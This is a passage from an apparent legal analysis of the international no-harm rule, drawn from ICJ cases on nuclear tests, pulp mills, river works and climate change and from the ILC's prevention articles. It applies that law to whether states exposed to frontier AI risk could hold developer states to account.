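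Australia based the Court's jurisdiction on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes and, alternatively, on the two countries' declarations under Article 36(2). The French declaration excluded disputes about national defence. France replied that the Court "manifestly" lacked jurisdiction, and it did not file arguments or attend the hearings.

On 22 June 1973 the Court voted eight to six to order interim measures, under which France was to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory until the Court gave judgment. France nevertheless carried out a series of tests that summer and another in 1974. Australia called this a "clear and deliberate breach" of the order. The Court did not rule on that accusation. In 2001, in a different case, it held for the first time that its interim orders are binding.

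On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice (1974) declined, by nine votes to six, to decide Australia's claim. It reasoned as follows:

1. Australia's real aim was to stop the tests, and a finding that they were illegal was only a means to that end.
2. Between June and October 1974 the French president and his ministers had announced that the atmospheric tests of that year would be the last.
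3. A public statement binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return.
4. France was therefore legally obliged to stop, so Australia had what it wanted and there was no longer a dispute to decide.

The first step is hard to reconcile with Australia's application, which asked the Court to "adjudge and declare" that further tests would be inconsistent with international law, and separately to order France to stop. Four of the dissenting judges objected in a joint opinion that Australia had a genuine claim to a ruling on legality. The third step was also surprising, because Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September that France had given his country no legal protection against further atmospheric tests. France had never accepted that the law required it to stop. The Court relied partly on statements that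 France made after the hearings, without asking Australia to comment on them.

The ruling on promises could still help exposed states. If the president of a developer state publicly undertook to forbid a certain kind of AI training, other states might be able to hold the country to it. But the Court said it would read promises restrictively when they limit a state's freedom of action, so ordinary speeches about responsible AI would not be enough.

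Two judges in the majority went further in separate opinions. Judge Gros thought no legal dispute had ever existed. He pointed out that Australia, in its diplomatic notes, had expressed regret and concern for ten years but had called the tests unlawful only in January 1973, after a change of government. Judge Forster wrote that France, like any other state, had "absolute sovereignty" in national defence. He saw the move to underground testing as a technical step forward, not a concession. These opinions were not the Court's, but Judge Gros's point suggests that a government may weaken a later claim under the no-harm rule if it spends years calling frontier AI worrying without calling any part of its development unlawful.

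The Court's 1974 judgment allowed the applicant to ask it to examine the situation again if something undermined the basis of the judgment. New Zealand made that request in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests in Polynesia. Kelly reported for Reuters that the Court refused by 12 votes to three. It held that the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests, so underground tests did not affect the basis of the judgment. The Court added that its decision did not prejudice states' obligations "to respect and protect the natural environment". France carried out six more tests and stopped testing for good in January 1996.

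### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The United States argued that the question was vague and abstract and that an answer might undermine disarmament talks. Britain, France and other states also wanted the Court to decline. The judges voted 13 to one to answer.

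Some governments argued that any use of nuclear weapons would break environmental law, and cited Principle 21 and Rio Principle 2. Others questioned whether those principles were binding. The International Court of Justice (1996) settled that point by declaring that international law now includes a general obligation on states to ensure that activities they control "respect the environment of other States" and of places that no state controls. It also described the environment as the living space and "very health of human beings, including generations unborn".

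That sentence is the best authority for the no-harm rule as custom. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, a report for the Institute of International Law, list three later judgments in which the Court reaffirmed the rule, in 1997, 2010 and 2015. But in that passage the Court did not survey state practice or opinio juris, the usual evidence of custom. "Respect" is also vaguer than Principle 21's "do not cause damage". For areas outside every state's jurisdiction, Brunnée and Schrijver note little concrete practice beyond general endorsements of the rule in resolutions and treaty preambles.

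The Court gave the duty only a small role in the case itself. It did not think that environmental treaties could have been meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. States had to take the environment into account when judging whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but environmental law did not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons. The judges therefore turned to the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict, and they gave the General Assembly six answers:

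| The Court's answer | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule prohibits it comprehensively and universally | 11–3 |
| It is unlawful if it violates the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
| It must comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
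| States must negotiate in good faith, and conclude, nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

The environmental duty does not appear among the answers, so the judges never voted on it separately.

On the second answer, the Court considered whether fifty years without nuclear war showed a customary ban. The United Nations' summary of the opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), records that the Court found states "profoundly divided" on this. Several of them still relied on deterrence, which only works if a state is prepared to use the weapons. The Court therefore could not find that states held back because they thought the law required it. Anyone trying to prove a special customary rule against building AGI would face the same difficulty while the leading states were racing to build it.

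The fifth answer came from two lines of reasoning that the Court could not reconcile. The law of armed conflict forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and the Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with that requirement. But it did not have enough basis to conclude that every possible use would be unlawful. It also said that it had to consider each state's right to survival and could not ignore the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years.

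The judges agreed more about nuclear weapons than the tied vote suggests, and their main disagreement was over the survival exception. Three of the seven who voted against the fifth answer, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the second because they thought the law already prohibited nuclear weapons altogether. With the seven who supported the fifth answer, that makes at least ten of the 14 judges who thought using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful.

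A developer state might try to invoke that exception by arguing that it had to build AGI first because a rival's AGI would threaten its survival. The opinion gives this argument little support. The Court was discussing self-defence, which under the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a company training a model in peacetime is not responding to one. The Court also left the question open rather than granting permission. A state exposed to the risk could even use the passage against the developer state, because the Court recognised the right of "every State" to survival, and a worldwide catastrophe would threaten states that had no part in causing it.

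Another passage helps exposed states more directly. The Court held that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons even though most of that law predates their invention. No government argued otherwise, and the United States, Britain and Russia expressly accepted it. This was a ruling on the law of war, but it weakens the claim that an established general rule cannot apply to a technology just because it is new.

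### The Marshall Islands against the nuclear powers

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014 the islands' government, which represents well under 100,000 people, filed cases against all nine states with nuclear weapons. It accused them of breaching the duty to negotiate disarmament, which the Court had unanimously affirmed in 1996. The cases tested whether a small state could win a judgment against a nuclear power for breaching a duty affirmed in an advisory opinion, which makes them relevant here even though they did not rest on the no-harm rule.

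Six of the cases never began because the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. A state in that position can ignore an application unless it consents, and none of the six consented, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had to defend themselves, because they had made declarations under Article 36(2) accepting the Court's jurisdiction, as The Diplomat's *No Luck for Marshall Islands in Nuclear Disarmament Case* (2016) explains.

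India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom all objected that they had no dispute with the Marshall Islands when the cases began. The International Court of Justice agreed on 5 October 2016, by nine votes to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the matter, according to the Court's press release, *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The Court never ruled on whether the three states had broken the law.

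The Court reasoned that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other side positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, in which it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. Britain had not attended the conference, and the Court found the speech too general because it did not identify what any particular state had done wrong. The Marshall Islands also cited the lawsuit itself as proof of a dispute, but the Court held that the dispute must already have existed when the case began.

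Judge James Crawford argued in dissent that the Court's earlier cases had not required this kind of awareness. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, accuses the Court of having "bowed to nuclear weapons States" and links the decision to the Court's refusal to rule in 1974. The criticism is fair in that the judges could easily have found a dispute. Everyone knew that the parties disagreed about disarmament, and the applicant could have fixed the defect by sending a new letter of complaint and then suing again.

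That also makes the defect easy for other states to avoid. Before going to court, an exposed state could write to a developer state, name the specific conduct it considered unlawful, cite the no-harm rule and ask for a reply. The Gambia sent a similar note to Myanmar in 2019, a month before suing it for genocide, and the Court accepted that a dispute existed.

### Which developer states could face a case

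Neither the United States nor China accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance. The United States declared its acceptance in 1946 but withdrew it, with effect from 1986, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. China's Nationalist government also declared its acceptance in 1946, and the People's Republic disowned that declaration in 1972. An exposed state could sue either country over AI only if that country agreed to the case or if both belonged to a treaty giving the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, and no such treaty on AI exists.

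Microsoft found that seven countries had produced the 200 best AI models. Of these, only Britain and Canada have declarations in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France withdrew its declaration in January 1974, while the Nuclear Tests cases were still pending. Israel ended its declaration in 1985, and South Korea has never made one.

Britain would be the most promising target for a lawsuit because Google DeepMind is based there, but its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction has wide exceptions. It excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members, which make up a large share of the exposed states. Less than a year after the Marshall Islands judgment, Britain also excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had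 also consented. It now requires six months' written notice of any claim. Britain could add an exception for AI just as easily, and it has reserved the right to amend the declaration with immediate effect.

### Recognition without judgment

Between 1972 and 2016, states that wanted the law to restrain nuclear powers gained recognition of two duties, but no judgment that a nuclear power had broken the law. Governments accepted a general duty not to damage the environment abroad, which the Court later declared to be law, and all 14 judges agreed on a duty to disarm. France avoided a ruling by making a promise, the survival exception left the hardest question open in 1996, and Britain, India and Pakistan won because the Court found that no dispute existed.

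Deference to powerful states is one explanation, and the narrow votes suggest that the judges had a real choice. But the rules on consent explain much of the pattern without any deference, since six of the nine nuclear states never had to appear in 2014. The Court has also ruled against a superpower on a security matter. In 1986 it found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting the Nicaraguan rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

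Litigation may still have had some influence on France, which ended its atmospheric tests within 18 months of the first lawsuit. But France also had practical reasons to stop, since it could by then test underground. It continued underground tests for about two more decades and still has nuclear weapons. A developer state might similarly accept limits on how its companies build frontier AI if it had a safer way to reach the same goal. The nuclear cases give much less reason to expect that a court could make it abandon the goal.

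## Duties that arise before any harm: river cases and the ILC articles

In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal made the no-harm rule depend on clear and convincing evidence of injury. Since then, judges and the ILC have added duties that apply before a dangerous activity starts. A state must study the risk, warn the states that might be harmed and discuss precautions with them. In 2010 the ICJ ruled against Uruguay over a pulp mill that had done no proven damage. These duties matter most where a lawsuit after the harm would come too late.

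### Two pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The river forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, which agreed in a 1975 treaty to manage it through a joint commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. The treaty sets out what a state must do before it allows works that might affect the river:

1. The state informs CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might significantly damage the other side.
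2. If it might, or if CARU cannot decide, the state notifies its neighbour through CARU and supplies the technical data.
3. The two states negotiate. If they have not agreed within 180 days, either can go to the ICJ.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) describes how Uruguay authorised two mills near the town of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The Spanish company ENCE received its initial environmental permit in October 2003 and the Finnish company Botnia received one in February 2005, although CARU had repeatedly asked for more information about both projects. ENCE abandoned its site in 2006. Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007, 18 months after Argentina sued.

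Argentina alleged that Uruguay had bypassed the procedure and that the mill polluted the river. It wanted the mill dismantled and sought compensation for losses in tourism and farming. Uruguay replied that Argentina had shown no harm, or risk of harm, that could justify dismantling the mill.

The International Court of Justice's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), explains that the Court ruled separately on Uruguay's procedural duties and found, by 13 votes to one, that Uruguay had breached them. Uruguay had not informed CARU before issuing the permits, had sent Argentina the environmental studies only afterwards, and had authorised construction while negotiations were continuing. The companies had given CARU some information, but the Court held that this could not replace information from the state.

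The Court found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duty to protect the river. It saw no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill's discharges had done harm. Argentina had argued for a precautionary approach, but the Court did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Two of the dissenters, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma, criticised the Court for weighing complex scientific evidence without appointing its own experts.

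Most of Uruguay's procedural duties came from the 1975 treaty, so they would not bind other states. But the Court held that general international law, and not just the treaty, requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned activity may cause significant transboundary harm. This is a study of the activity's likely effects, made before it goes ahead. The Court left the content of the study to each state's domestic law, which gives governments considerable freedom to decide how thorough the study must be. It also found that the instruments Argentina cited created no duty to consult the people living nearby, though Uruguay had consulted them.

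Argentina won little in practice. The Court held that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction. It refused to order the mill's removal because Uruguay had broken no substantive duty and had been free to build once the negotiations failed in February 2006. A government that cares more about a project than about its reputation could accept that outcome.

### A road, a dredger and a disputed wetland

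The next two cases concerned the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua and runs along part of its border with Costa Rica. In 2010 Costa Rica sued over Nicaragua's dredging of the river and activities in a wetland that both states claimed. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Costa Rica alleged that Nicaragua had invaded its territory and dug a channel there. In 2011 Nicaragua sued over Route 1856, a road Costa Rica was building along more than 100 kilometres of the river. Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had not assessed the road's effects and that sediment from it was washing into the river.

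The Court joined the cases and decided them in December 2015. No treaty like the one between Argentina and Uruguay supplied a full procedure, so the judges drew one from general international law. A state must first find out whether its project carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith about precautions.

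| Activity | Procedure | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua's dredging | No breach, because there was no risk of significant harm and so no duty to assess, notify or consult | Costa Rica proved no significant harm |
| Costa Rica's road | Breach of the duty to carry out an impact assessment | Nicaragua proved no significant harm |
| Nicaragua's channels in the wetland | Not decisive | Breach of Costa Rica's sovereignty, because the land was Costa Rican |

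In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by failing to assess the road's environmental impact before building it, but not by harming the river. The Court found that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua's occupation of the wetland had created an emergency, but the Court found none that would excuse the failure to assess. Costa Rica's studies after construction began came too late. The remedy was again only a declaration, though the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 in a separate 2018 ruling for damage on Costa Rican soil.

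The Court did not decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because that duty depends on the result of an assessment and Costa Rica had never made a proper one. This leaves a gap in the procedure, since a state that skips the assessment may escape a finding on the later steps.

### Can a careless state break the rule before any harm occurs?

Both judgments show that a state can be in breach before any harm occurs, at least by failing to carry out the required procedure. Costa Rica was in breach although its road had done no significant damage. It is less clear whether a state breaches the central duty of prevention if it runs a dangerous activity carelessly and nothing goes wrong. The Court rejected the substantive claims in 2015 because neither side had proved significant harm. John Dugard, a judge appointed for the case by Costa Rica, wanted the duty to assess to be separate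 from due diligence. Otherwise, he warned, a state could point to the absence of harm and argue that it never had to assess anything.

In 2011 another court, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, went a little further when it advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore the deep seabed. According to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the chamber said that a sponsoring state that fails in its duties commits a wrongful act even if no damage follows. Customary law then determines the consequences. The chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence. Its opinion was advisory and concerned a special treaty regime, so an exposed state could cite it to support a claim before any harm but could not rely on it alone.

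### What the ILC articles cover

The ILC had worked on the same problem since 1978, because its project on state responsibility dealt only with wrongful acts. Factories, dams and reactors are usually lawful, but they can harm a neighbour even when everyone takes care. The Commission's members disagreed for years about what should follow if a state neglected prevention. According to Pemmaraju, who became the ILC's special rapporteur in 1997, an early outline gave other states no right of action for such neglect. His predecessor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that proposal but would have allowed redress only once harm had occurred. The ILC eventually separated prevention from compensation and finished its work on prevention in 2001.

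The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of 19 articles with a commentary, apply to activities that international law does not prohibit. A neighbouring state can therefore demand precautions without having to argue that the activity itself is illegal. The "state of origin" is the state where the activity takes place, or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. If two states have competing jurisdiction, the commentary gives priority to the state where the activity takes place, so the host of a foreign-owned plant would have the first duty to act.

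The harm must come from the activity's "physical consequences". The ILC added this limit to exclude damage from monetary, social and economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that causes a recession abroad. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons store, the risk that the store will explode is covered, but the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war is not. A developer state could similarly argue that the articles cover a fire in a data centre but not the misuse of a model trained there.

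The definition of risk is broader. Like the definition in the Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution, it covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, because the ILC looked at the combined effect of likelihood and size. Multiplication is the simplest way to combine them, though the articles do not prescribe it. By that method, an even chance of $20 million in damage and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 billion in damage both equal $10 million. A very small chance of merely significant harm falls outside the definition.

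"Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. This is a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" of the Trail award. The harm must be measurable by factual and objective standards. Whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot avoid its duties by remaining ignorant. New knowledge can bring an existing activity within the articles. The ILC declined to list dangerous activities because technology would soon make any list out of date.

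### From the permit to the consultation

Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk. The standard is due diligence, which the commentary compares to the care expected of a good government. More dangerous activities require more care. The ILC cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain had let private shipyards supply warships to the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that a state also has to amend its laws if they are too weak. A government therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its laws gave it no power to intervene.

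The main procedural duties follow the life of a project:

| Stage | What the state of origin must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (article 6) | Require a permit for every activity covered, including existing ones and major changes, and end the permission where necessary if the operator breaks its terms | The state chooses the form of the permit and may let existing activities continue while it considers them |
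| Assessment (article 7) | Base its decision on a study of possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment | The operator may do the study, and domestic law settles the details |
| Notification (article 8) | Warn the states at risk, send them the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding | The duty arises only if the assessment shows a risk |
| Consultation (article 9) | Discuss preventive measures in good faith if any state concerned asks | The other states have no veto |
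| Operation and aftermath (article 12) | Exchange information useful for prevention during the activity, and after it ends for as long as the states concerned think appropriate, for example if it leaves nuclear waste | The duty covers only available information |
| Emergency (articles 16 and 17) | Prepare contingency plans and report an emergency without delay | Other states help with the plans only where appropriate |

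The state has to regulate a private project but does not have to run the safety measures itself. If a company prepares the risk assessment, the ILC expects a public or other designated authority to evaluate it on the government's behalf, and expects the government to accept responsibility for the conclusions.

A state that has received no warning can start the process itself under article 11. It must have reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk and set them out in a documented explanation. The state of origin must then either notify it properly or explain in writing why it need not. If that answer does not satisfy the other state, the two must consult. During the talks, the other state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. This may be the most useful provision for an exposed state, which can invoke it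 without waiting for the state of origin to admit a risk.

### Weighing interests and keeping secrets

Consultations under the articles aim for an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 gives a list of factors, in no order of priority, and lets states add others:

- the degree of risk, and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm;
- the social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state;
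- the risk to the environment and the possibility of restoring it;
- how far each side is willing to help pay for prevention;
- whether the activity would remain economically viable, and whether it could take place elsewhere, by other means or not at all;
- the safety standards that the other state applies to similar activities, and those used internationally.

The list favours letting a valuable project continue with precautions. According to the commentary, prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes uneconomic. That is sensible for a paper mill, but harder to defend where the possible harm is an irreparable disaster. In such a case, the states at risk can rely on the first factor. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account and keep up its precautions.

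Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property. The ILC calls this a narrow exception. The state must still provide as much as it can in good faith, for example a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. But the state itself first decides what is vital, and a neighbour would have difficulty showing that it decided wrongly. After six months without agreement on how to settle a dispute, either side can insist on a fact-finding commission. The states only have to consider its report in good faith.

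### The articles' legal status

The ILC recommended that governments turn the articles into a treaty, but they have not. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) only commended the articles to governments "once again", invited more comments on what form they should take, and put the subject on the agenda of the session that opens in 2027.

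Parts of the articles bind states anyway, as customary law. Pemmaraju argues that courts have confirmed the main components, including due diligence, prior authorisation based on an assessment, and cooperation with the states at risk. He is not a neutral judge, since he was the special rapporteur who saw the articles through, but the two river judgments support him on assessment, notification and consultation. They do not similarly support the six-month wait or compulsory fact-finding. The articles also require states to inform the public at risk, including people abroad, and to find out their views. A state at risk would do best to rely on the duties that the ICJ has endorsed and cite the rest as good practice.

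### When a careful state causes harm anyway

Because the rule requires only due diligence, victims have no claim against a state that took proper care but failed to prevent an accident. At first, Barbosa proposed making the state of origin strictly liable, so that it would pay without proof of fault. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Developing countries were also wary of answering for multinational companies whose plants they could not effectively supervise. They were thinking of Bhopal, India, where gas from a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in 1984. Barbosa later proposed that operators should be strictly liable, and that states should pay only if they had failed in their own duties.

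The ILC took a similar approach in its 2006 *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, whose preamble accepts that incidents may occur even when a state has complied with its duties of prevention. The principles recommend that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation, usually by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance. Industry funds and, if necessary, public money should cover any shortfall. The principles have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they are also limited to physical consequences. They are not a treaty and only set out what states "should" do, so a victim relying on them gets nothing unless a government has passed the necessary laws. No company or insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe.

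The Space Liability Convention, by contrast, makes the launching state itself strictly liable for damage on the ground. Canada invoked it after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over the country's north on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor. Nobody was hurt. Canadian and American teams searched a huge area of snow and ice, and the operation cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million, the costs it would not otherwise have incurred. It argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. It also complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it that the satellite was about to fall.

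In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half the claim. The settlement did not mention the convention and contained no admission of liability. Canada's case was unusually strong because nobody doubted whose satellite it was and Canada did not have to prove carelessness, yet it recovered only about a fifth of what it had spent. The case shows that strict liability can lead a powerful state to pay, but it is weak evidence that such a rule exists outside the treaty.

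### Chernobyl

No treaty of that kind applied when the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, the radiation set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Moscow published a short statement that evening. Fallout contaminated large parts of Europe. Governments destroyed food and compensated their farmers, and Britain did not lift its last restrictions on sheep until 2012.

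No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, although several reserved the right to do so. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on civil liability for nuclear accidents and did not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Other governments also had reactors of their own and may not have wanted a precedent that could later cost them money. The absence of claims therefore does not prove that they thought the Soviet Union had acted lawfully. But custom depends on what states do, and they chose not to invoke the no-harm rule.

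In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent poisons into the Rhine. According to the ILC's commentary, which relies on newspaper reports from the time, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for failing to regulate the industry with due diligence. The admission cost Switzerland much less than a similar one would have cost the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, because the damage was much smaller and Sandoz, which was solvent, settled the compensation claims.

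Governments responded to Chernobyl by adopting, within five months, one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. Under the first, a state must report an accident that could matter for radiation safety abroad, giving its time and place, the likely cause, the nature of the release, the weather and the expected spread of the radiation. Governments found it much harder to agree on blame, and the convention does not provide for compensation. The duty to notify begins only after an accident, but Pemmaraju connects it with a broader principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which states should also give advance notice of activities that may cause significant environmental harm.

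### Solar geoengineering

Some environmental lawyers argue that these duties already restrict solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The best-known method would use aircraft to spread sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere. One rich state could probably do this alone, and every country would feel the effects. The spraying might shift monsoon rains or damage the ozone layer, and if it stopped suddenly after some decades, temperatures could rise very fast.

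The legal argument follows the steps in the river cases. A large geoengineering deployment is a physical activity with at least a low probability of disastrous harm abroad, so the state responsible would have to assess the risk, notify almost every other state and consult them before starting. In a stronger version of the argument, no state could meet the due diligence standard, because it could not test the full effects without deploying the technology and might be unable to stop safely. On this view, the no-harm rule amounts to a ban for now. Supporters also cite a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which asked governments not to allow geoengineering until there was an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small experiments. That decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention.

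The objection to the stronger version is that neither the ICJ nor the ILC has given the states at risk a right to stop a project, so a government that had assessed and consulted carefully could claim that it was free to proceed. It could also argue that global warming is already causing transboundary harm, which geoengineering might reduce. Balancing the interests equitably would then mean weighing one danger against another, and some of the most vulnerable states might favour deployment. These points count against a ban, but they don't remove the duties to assess and consult.

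Pemmaraju thinks that the ILC articles do not suit climate change and harm to the global commons, where nobody can trace the damage to a particular source, and that such problems need separate treatment. This is only partly convincing for geoengineering. It would be hard to prove that the spraying caused a particular drought, but everyone would know who had done it, and the duties to assess and consult do not depend on proof of damage.

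State practice offers little guidance so far. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico without asking permission. The balloons carried small amounts of sulphur dioxide, and Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. It relied on its authority over its own territory and made no claim against the United States. Governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and again in 2024 to agree even on a joint study of the technology.

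Geoengineering resembles AGI development more closely than a pulp mill does, because in both cases a few actors could expose the whole world to danger while promising it a benefit. But particles in the stratosphere plainly have physical consequences, so opponents of geoengineering avoid a dispute about the scope of the ILC articles that anyone bringing a claim about software would face.

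## The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion

Each of the river cases involved two neighbouring states and a few identifiable projects. Greenhouse gases come from every country and mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a flood in one state to a power station in another. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ held unanimously that the no-harm rule still applies to these emissions. The opinion is the Court's fullest account of the rule so far, and it matters for frontier AI mainly because it deals with a worldwide danger that comes largely from private companies in several states.

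### How Vanuatu got its question to the Court

In 2011 Palau tried to have the UN General Assembly ask the Court about climate damage, but it could not gather enough support. The later campaign began with law students at the University of the South Pacific, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's briefing. The government of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of roughly 300,000 people, took up their idea and looked for allies. On 29 March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request without a vote. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) records that 132 states had co-sponsored it (paragraph 47).

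The request's drafters asked the Court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are for states that "have caused significant harm" to it, with particular attention to small island states and future generations. They also told the Court to consider due diligence and the prevention of significant environmental harm, so the judges could hardly avoid the no-harm rule. The drafters did not name any state as a wrongdoer, which probably helped them avoid a vote.

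Vanuatu could not have sued the United States or China without their consent. But the General Assembly may ask the Court for advice on any legal question, and the Court refuses only for "compelling reasons" (paragraph 46). The large emitters could therefore argue against Vanuatu but could not block the proceedings by withholding consent. At the hearings in December 2024, the judges heard 96 states and 11 international organisations, more than in any earlier case.

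### What an advisory opinion can do

An advisory opinion is not binding, but the rules it describes already bind states if the Court has described them correctly. Later courts tend to assume that the Court's description is correct. In 2019, for example, the Court advised that Britain should give up the Chagos Islands. Britain rejected the advice, but two years later a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) treated the status of the islands as settled in a dispute over the sea border between Mauritius and the Maldives. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

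The ICJ declined to decide whether any particular state had broken the law, because that depends on the facts of each case (paragraphs 106 to 108). It also said that a court can only state existing law and cannot anticipate what governments may agree later (paragraph 100).

The Court read the second question as covering only unlawful conduct, so it did not consider what a careful state owes for harm that happens anyway (paragraph 105). Some participants wanted it to apply the "polluter pays" principle, but it found that the principle applies between states only if a treaty provides for it (paragraph 160). The opinion therefore does not support an exposed state's claim for compensation without proof of carelessness.

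### The argument over a global harm

The participants generally agreed that customary international law requires states to prevent significant environmental harm, but they disagreed about whether this duty extends to the climate. Most thought the rule was general enough to cover climate change, and Vanuatu argued that a handful of large emitters had breached it over many decades. Others replied that the rule had so far covered only direct harm from one state to another, whereas climate change is global and results from many separate activities (paragraph 133).

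Opponents' second argument was based on the climate treaties. The United States told the hearings that those treaties were the clearest and most specific expression of what states had agreed to. Several governments went further and claimed that the treaties displaced customary law altogether. Lawyers call this *lex specialis*, the idea that a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The argument mattered because the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state draw up its own plan for cutting emissions. If the treaties were the only law, a state with a weak plan would face less legal risk, and a state outside them would face almost none. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2025) attributes the argument to some high-emitting countries and describes its rejection as crucial.

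The Court answered that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or states intended it to. It found neither conflict nor such intent, and noted that the treaties' preambles refer to other rules (paragraphs 167 to 170).

To decide the scope of the no-harm rule, the Court returned to its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already applied the duty to areas that no state controls (paragraph 134). Since those areas have no government to object to cross-border pollution, the Court concluded that the duty also covers "global environmental concerns". It later quoted the Trail Smelter sentence in full, including the words about fumes and clear evidence, as the first recognition of the principle (paragraph 272).

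One weakness in this reasoning is that the Court did not survey what states had done about harm to the climate. The 1996 sentence came without a survey too, so a sceptic could object that the judges were largely citing themselves. The participants' agreement on the basic rule is better evidence of opinio juris. The judges' unanimity also adds some weight. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a post on an international law blog, stresses that they agreed on every point of the formal answer. The 14 judges included one from the United States and one from China. Judges do not speak for their governments, but the result is hard to dismiss as the view of one bloc.

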